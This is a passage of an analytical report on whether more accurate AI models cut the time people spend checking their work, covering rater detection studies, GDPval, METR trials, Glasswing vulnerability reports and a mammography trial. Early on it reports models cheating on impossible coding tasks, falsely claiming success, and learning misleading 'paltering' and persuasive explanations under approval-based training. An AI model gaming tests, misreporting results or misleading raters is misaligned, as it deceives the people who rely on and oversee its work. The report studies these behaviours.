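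The repaired training cut the error rate from 51% to 28%. If reviewers caught 53% of errors before training and 30% afterwards, as in the original experiment with general ratings, missed errors would fall from about 24 to 20 per hundred answers. The gain in accuracy would therefore outweigh even the full loss of detection that Wen and colleagues measured.

Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval teaches persuasion mainly when the model cannot find the right answer and the rater cannot check its work. Newer models still face such situations. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures do not measure how often a reviewer would have believed the models.

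*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased both approval and misleading language. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results don't show whether readers noticed that the language was misleading.

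### Accuracy and detection in newer models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models, from small open ones to Grok-4. Three inexpensive commercial models rated each answer as right or wrong, once from the answer alone and once with its explanation. The paper divides the wrong answers into those the raters accepted without the explanation and those they rejected, and reports the share of each group that the raters caught once they saw the explanation. The overall detection rate with explanations must lie between these two figures, which gives a range for the share of errors missed.

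| Model | Questions | Wrong answers per 100 | Share caught | Missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School arithmetic | 22.1 | 60–76% | 5.2–9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | School arithmetic | 4.1 | 7–26% | 3.0–3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | General knowledge | 43.7 | 48–84% | 6.8–22.8 |
| Grok-4 | General knowledge | 28.4 | 7–20% | 22.8–26.3 |

In arithmetic, the raters caught few of DeepSeek-V3's errors, but it made so few that they still missed fewer than with Llama. In general knowledge, Grok-4 made a third fewer errors than OLMo 2, but the raters missed at least as many. With DeepSeek-V3, they missed between 12 and 16 errors per hundred general knowledge questions, which could be more or fewer than with OLMo 2.

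The Grok-4 result suggests that reviewers can miss more errors from a more accurate model, but this may not apply to human reviewers. The raters were AI models, which often share a stronger model's mistakes. Some of Grok-4's "errors" may also be faults in the answer key, and each test had only 200 questions.

Zhu and colleagues ran a small study in which 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the study was too small to show that explanations did harm.

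Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through their training to see whether training itself makes errors harder to detect. One of them, Tulu 3.1, first imitated example answers and then learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Before the preference training, raters who saw the model's explanations caught 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had accepted without them. After it, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues think the training made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

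Selection could also explain the drop that Zhu and colleagues attribute to persuasion. The error rate fell from 34% to 18% over the same stage, so the questions that Tulu still got wrong were probably harder, and they did not limit the comparison to questions it got wrong both times. The measure is also noisy, since they report both 66% and 51% for the finished Tulu model on the same test, a gap larger than the drop itself. In any case, missed errors fell by more than a quarter if the mix of errors that raters had accepted and rejected without an explanation stayed the same.

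Zhu and colleagues found that changing the style of the explanations, by using numbered steps, simpler language or expressions of doubt, did not reliably make errors easier to spot. Adding outside information worked better. In mathematics, marking where the answer disagreed with other attempts helped. For factual questions, it helped to have a stronger model check each claim and add a note beside any it found wrong or could not verify.

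### Training against errors that people miss

Developers can also penalize hard-to-see errors more heavily during training. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* with models that answer questions about pictures. They first had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched images. Five people judged each statement, with a limit of 20 seconds. An error was "obvious" if at least 80% of people caught it. It was "elusive" if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but typically took more than 12 seconds. For one picture of a boat, 80% of people rejected the false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the false claim that the boat was wooden.

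In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward whenever its answer was correct. Pang and colleagues' version added a penalty for wrong answers:

penalty = λ × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.8 for a mistake about the wooden boat and 0.2 for one about the sky. The training program raised λ when the model made too many hard-to-see errors and lowered it when the model made few.

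They trained three models and tested how well people detected errors from one of them, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Ten people judged 100 wrong sentences from each version of the model without knowing which version had written them. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people missed.

| Version | Accuracy | Detection rate | Time per sentence | Missed errors per 100 |
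|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds | 11.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds | 9.1 |
| With the penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds | 4.8 |

Ordinary training made errors harder to detect but still reduced the number that went undetected. By the break-even condition, the detection rate would have had to fall to 48% to cancel the gain in accuracy. Training with the penalty did better on every measure and cut undetected errors by more than half.

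Selection probably explains at least part of the fall in detection after ordinary training, because training removed obvious errors faster than elusive ones. The error rate fell by 58% on items with obvious errors and by 36% on items with elusive ones. The reward also depended on correct answers instead of approval, so it did not directly encourage persuasiveness.

The improvement with the penalty is harder to explain. If the test items had the same mix of obvious and elusive errors as the full dataset, elusive errors made up about 48% of the original model's errors, 59% after ordinary training and 55% with the penalty. People should then have found the penalised version's errors somewhat harder to detect than the original's, but they found them easier. The penalty may have changed the errors in ways these two categories do not capture, or the difference may come from how Pang and colleagues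 measured detection.

The researchers measured accuracy on questions about images but detection on longer descriptions, for which the models were told to guess boldly about unclear details. The missed errors in the table are therefore only illustrative. To test detection, they picked out the wrong sentences and added only about ten correct ones for every hundred wrong ones, and they did not report false alarms. People would probably detect fewer errors in ordinary work, where most sentences are right.

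The method also requires people to judge the training questions first. That is practical for a picture that takes 20 seconds to check, but a legal memo takes much more work. Kirchner and colleagues' training for legible solutions avoids this work by using a small model in place of the human judge.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Some wrong answers show the reader no sign of error. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on its devices, in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. Of the 3,019 short answers they collected with a stated confidence of at least 80%, only 858 were right.

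A program tried to predict which answers were right from 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The results for three other small models were between 0.54 and 0.64.

Pandey and colleagues did not test human reviewers. The 15 features describe the form of an answer, so a person who knows the subject or looks up the facts could still find the errors. The audit also includes an easy way to find many of them, which is to ask each question five times and have the model decline if its answers disagree. This cut confident answers to questions with a false premise from 75% to 3%. On ordinary factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the answers the model still gave from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions.

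The audit is weak evidence that errors become harder to see as models improve, because it did not compare older and newer versions. The audited model was wrong in 72% of its confident answers, and those errors were already almost impossible to recognise from their appearance. A stronger model's errors in short factual answers may therefore not be much harder to recognise.

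## Total checking time in real work

Even if a better model's errors are no harder to spot, people may not spend less time checking its work, because they may ask for more documents, or longer or harder ones, and so have more to check. Few researchers have timed the checking itself, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### OpenAI's estimate of time saved

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare the results with human work. They then estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. In the simplest version, the professional asks once, reviews the draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is:

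T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Across 220 tasks, a task took an average of 404 minutes without AI, and reviewing a model's draft took an average of 109 minutes. If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w, where M is the time the model takes to produce a draft, R is the time to review it, and w is the share of drafts the professional accepts.

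Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work. The table shows the resulting speed relative to working without AI. A figure below 1 means the professional would lose time.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
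| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 wrote each draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the professionals, but review and rework reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. A professional saves time only if they accept more than about 28% of the drafts. That threshold is the time it takes to generate and review a draft, divided by the time it takes the professional to do the task alone.

The next table applies the formulas to acceptance rates of 40% and 80%, again with 4.5 minutes per draft.

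| Minutes per task | 40% accepted | 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One try: reviewing | 109 | 109 |
| One try: redoing the task | 242 | 81 |
| One try: total | 356 | 194 |
| Repeated tries: reviewing | 273 | 136 |
| Repeated tries: total | 284 | 142 |

With one try, the better model saves 162 minutes per task, all from less rework. Checking takes 109 minutes with either model, so its share of the total time rises from 31% to 56%. With repeated tries, the better model halves checking time because the professional reads an average of 1.25 drafts per task instead of 2.5. In this calculation, higher accuracy shortens checking only by reducing the number of rejected drafts.

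The two rates could also come from judging the same model by two different standards. Professionals would probably accept many drafts slightly worse than their own. When other experts reassessed the drafts on which GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, roughly 82% of its drafts may have been fit to use.

### What the estimate leaves out

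The formula has no term for missed errors. If a reviewer accepts a bad draft, nobody redoes the task, so the work appears 404 minutes faster. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is at most about 2% of all its drafts. At a 40% acceptance rate, the professional saves 48 minutes per task, or about 160 hours over 200 tasks. Missing one catastrophic draft among those 200 could cost more than the saved hours are worth.

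Some of the other omissions make the model look worse than it is. A professional can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and human work needs review too. Lijo calculates that GPT-5 would make the work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast, depending on how much rework the rejected drafts need. The speedup can't exceed 3.56 even if rework takes no time, because someone still has to review every draft. But the tasks came with full instructions, which real work often lacks, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

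An older experiment measured both time and errors. According to Lijo, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved an average of 11.5 minutes each (30%) but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

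*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the 220 GDPval tasks and separately records the time experts spend working with AI, including prompting, monitoring, review and correction. But its main results use the time experts take without AI, so they do not test OpenAI's estimate.

Reviewers can also keep checking long after they stop finding errors. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 short financial briefs without a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 20 of its drafts without knowing Haiku's record, checked every figure and corrected nothing. The two models together took 3.2 times as long as Sonnet working alone. The reviewer was an AI model, but a person who doesn't know a model's error rate has the same reason to keep checking everything.

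### Trials with software developers

The evaluation group METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on working time, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

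Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes, it would still have taken 8% longer than without AI, so checking accounted for only part of the slowdown. The developers' deep knowledge of their projects probably also contributed, because it left less for AI to add.

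Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now out of date. METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones for a follow-up that began in August 2025. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. The figures also cover total working time, so they don't show whether checking became quicker.

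### Harder tasks and more of them

Some developers in the follow-up also told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents. This change in tasks can keep checking time high even as a model improves at everything. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and did worse as tasks got longer.

Suppose a professional accepts 60% of an older model's drafts on short tasks and 30% on long ones. A newer model raises these rates to 80% and 60%, and the professional switches from short tasks to long ones. They still accept 60% of the drafts they review. If a short task takes 30 minutes to review (120 to do by hand) and a long one takes 109 (404 by hand), the time they spend checking each task has more than tripled.

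The professional is still better off with the newer model, which saves 133 minutes per task instead of 42, ignoring the time the models take. Spending more time on checking can therefore be worthwhile when it allows people to hand over more valuable work, if the reviews catch the serious errors.

People may also spend the saved time on less valuable work. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both figures may be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

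Records from software companies suggest that each reviewer now has more to read. At the company that He and colleagues followed to April 2026, each reviewer came to handle about 1.6 times as many pull requests, not counting those that no human reviewed, and the median pull request became 74% longer. To review them in the same total hours, reviewers would have had to read nearly three times as fast.

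A larger but weaker source supports the same conclusion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams' work. Among 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual productivity had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. "Review time" may include time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, so it could grow faster than the time people spend reading.

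### When other people do the checking

A person who uses a model can also save time by leaving the checking to someone else. For example, when people report security flaws in open-source software, its maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to work out whether each flaw is real before they can fix it.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as suspected flaws before anyone has sorted through them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 candidates in six months, and named human checking as the bottleneck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers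 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November. That is about six times the rate at which people had been reviewing them.

Anthropic lists 7,349 of the candidates in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Number |
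|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of about 12% (629 of 5,087). According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 629 include flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic's report. Even the higher figure is low, but many of the reports were recent, and a flaw can remain unfixed either because nobody has checked the report or because the repair is difficult.

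In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Both measures get around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by leaving the checking to the maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, has published results for 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones and nine still awaited assessment. About three quarters of the assessed reports were therefore false alarms.

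Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings were true. According to Cornelißen, this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and findings count as true even if they are duplicates or maintainers decline to fix them. The figure therefore does not indicate how many unchecked reports are worth a maintainer's time.

Claude's severity ratings don't help much in deciding which reports to read first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on security flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

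Maintainers also have less time to respond. People who find a flaw usually keep the details private for a fixed period so that maintainers can fix it. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

The extra work comes partly from better models. Anthropic notes that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive good ones. A maintainer can dismiss a nonsensical report at once, but a plausible one may take hours to investigate. In May, Stenberg spent hours on five findings that Anthropic had described as confirmed, and only one was a security flaw, and it was minor. The work may still be worthwhile, because attackers could exploit the real flaws if nobody fixed them.

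*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of publicly disclosed flaws across the software industry more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. But such records may leave out reports that nobody has dealt with yet, so a backlog could grow without affecting the average repair time.

Senders can spare maintainers much of this work by checking reports first. Cornelißen's AI-based service checks each flaw and adds evidence that maintainers can reproduce before it sends a report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The service is far smaller than Glasswing, partly because the checks limit how many flaws it can report.

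### A measured saving in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce checking without harming detection comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The AI in the trial analyses X-ray images and is not a language model.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the trial, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and all others to one, and helped the radiologists interpret the images. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A hundred mammograms therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44.3% measured in the trial. The reduction in hours would be smaller if each reading took longer with the software.

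The interim results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

To estimate how many cancers the radiologists had missed, the researchers also counted those that doctors diagnosed between screenings, although some of these grow after the mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, which could be chance, and that the share of cancers found at screening was 6.7 percentage points higher. Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists, as the smaller experiment with 27 radiologists showed, but any such effect in MASAI was not large enough to lower detection overall.

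Most work with language models lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. The number of mammograms depends on how many women the programme invites, so reading them faster did not increase it. A law firm, however, may order three times as many memos if they become cheaper. The radiologists also answered the same narrow question about every image, whereas someone checking a memo has to look for many kinds of error.

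The screening programme also started with two human readers per mammogram, so it could drop one for lower-risk mammograms and still have a person read every scan. Most legal memos have only one reviewer, so if a firm dropped a reader, nobody would check the memo.

Doctors usually diagnose a missed cancer once the patient falls ill. But when a client loses money over a wrong notice date, the firm may never connect the loss with how it checked the memo.

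A firm could still run a similar trial on a small scale. It could randomly assign a fixed number of lease memos to full or reduced checking, then have another lawyer check a sample from both groups against the original files. The trial would take lawyers extra time before it could save them any, and they would have to repeat it when the firm changed models.
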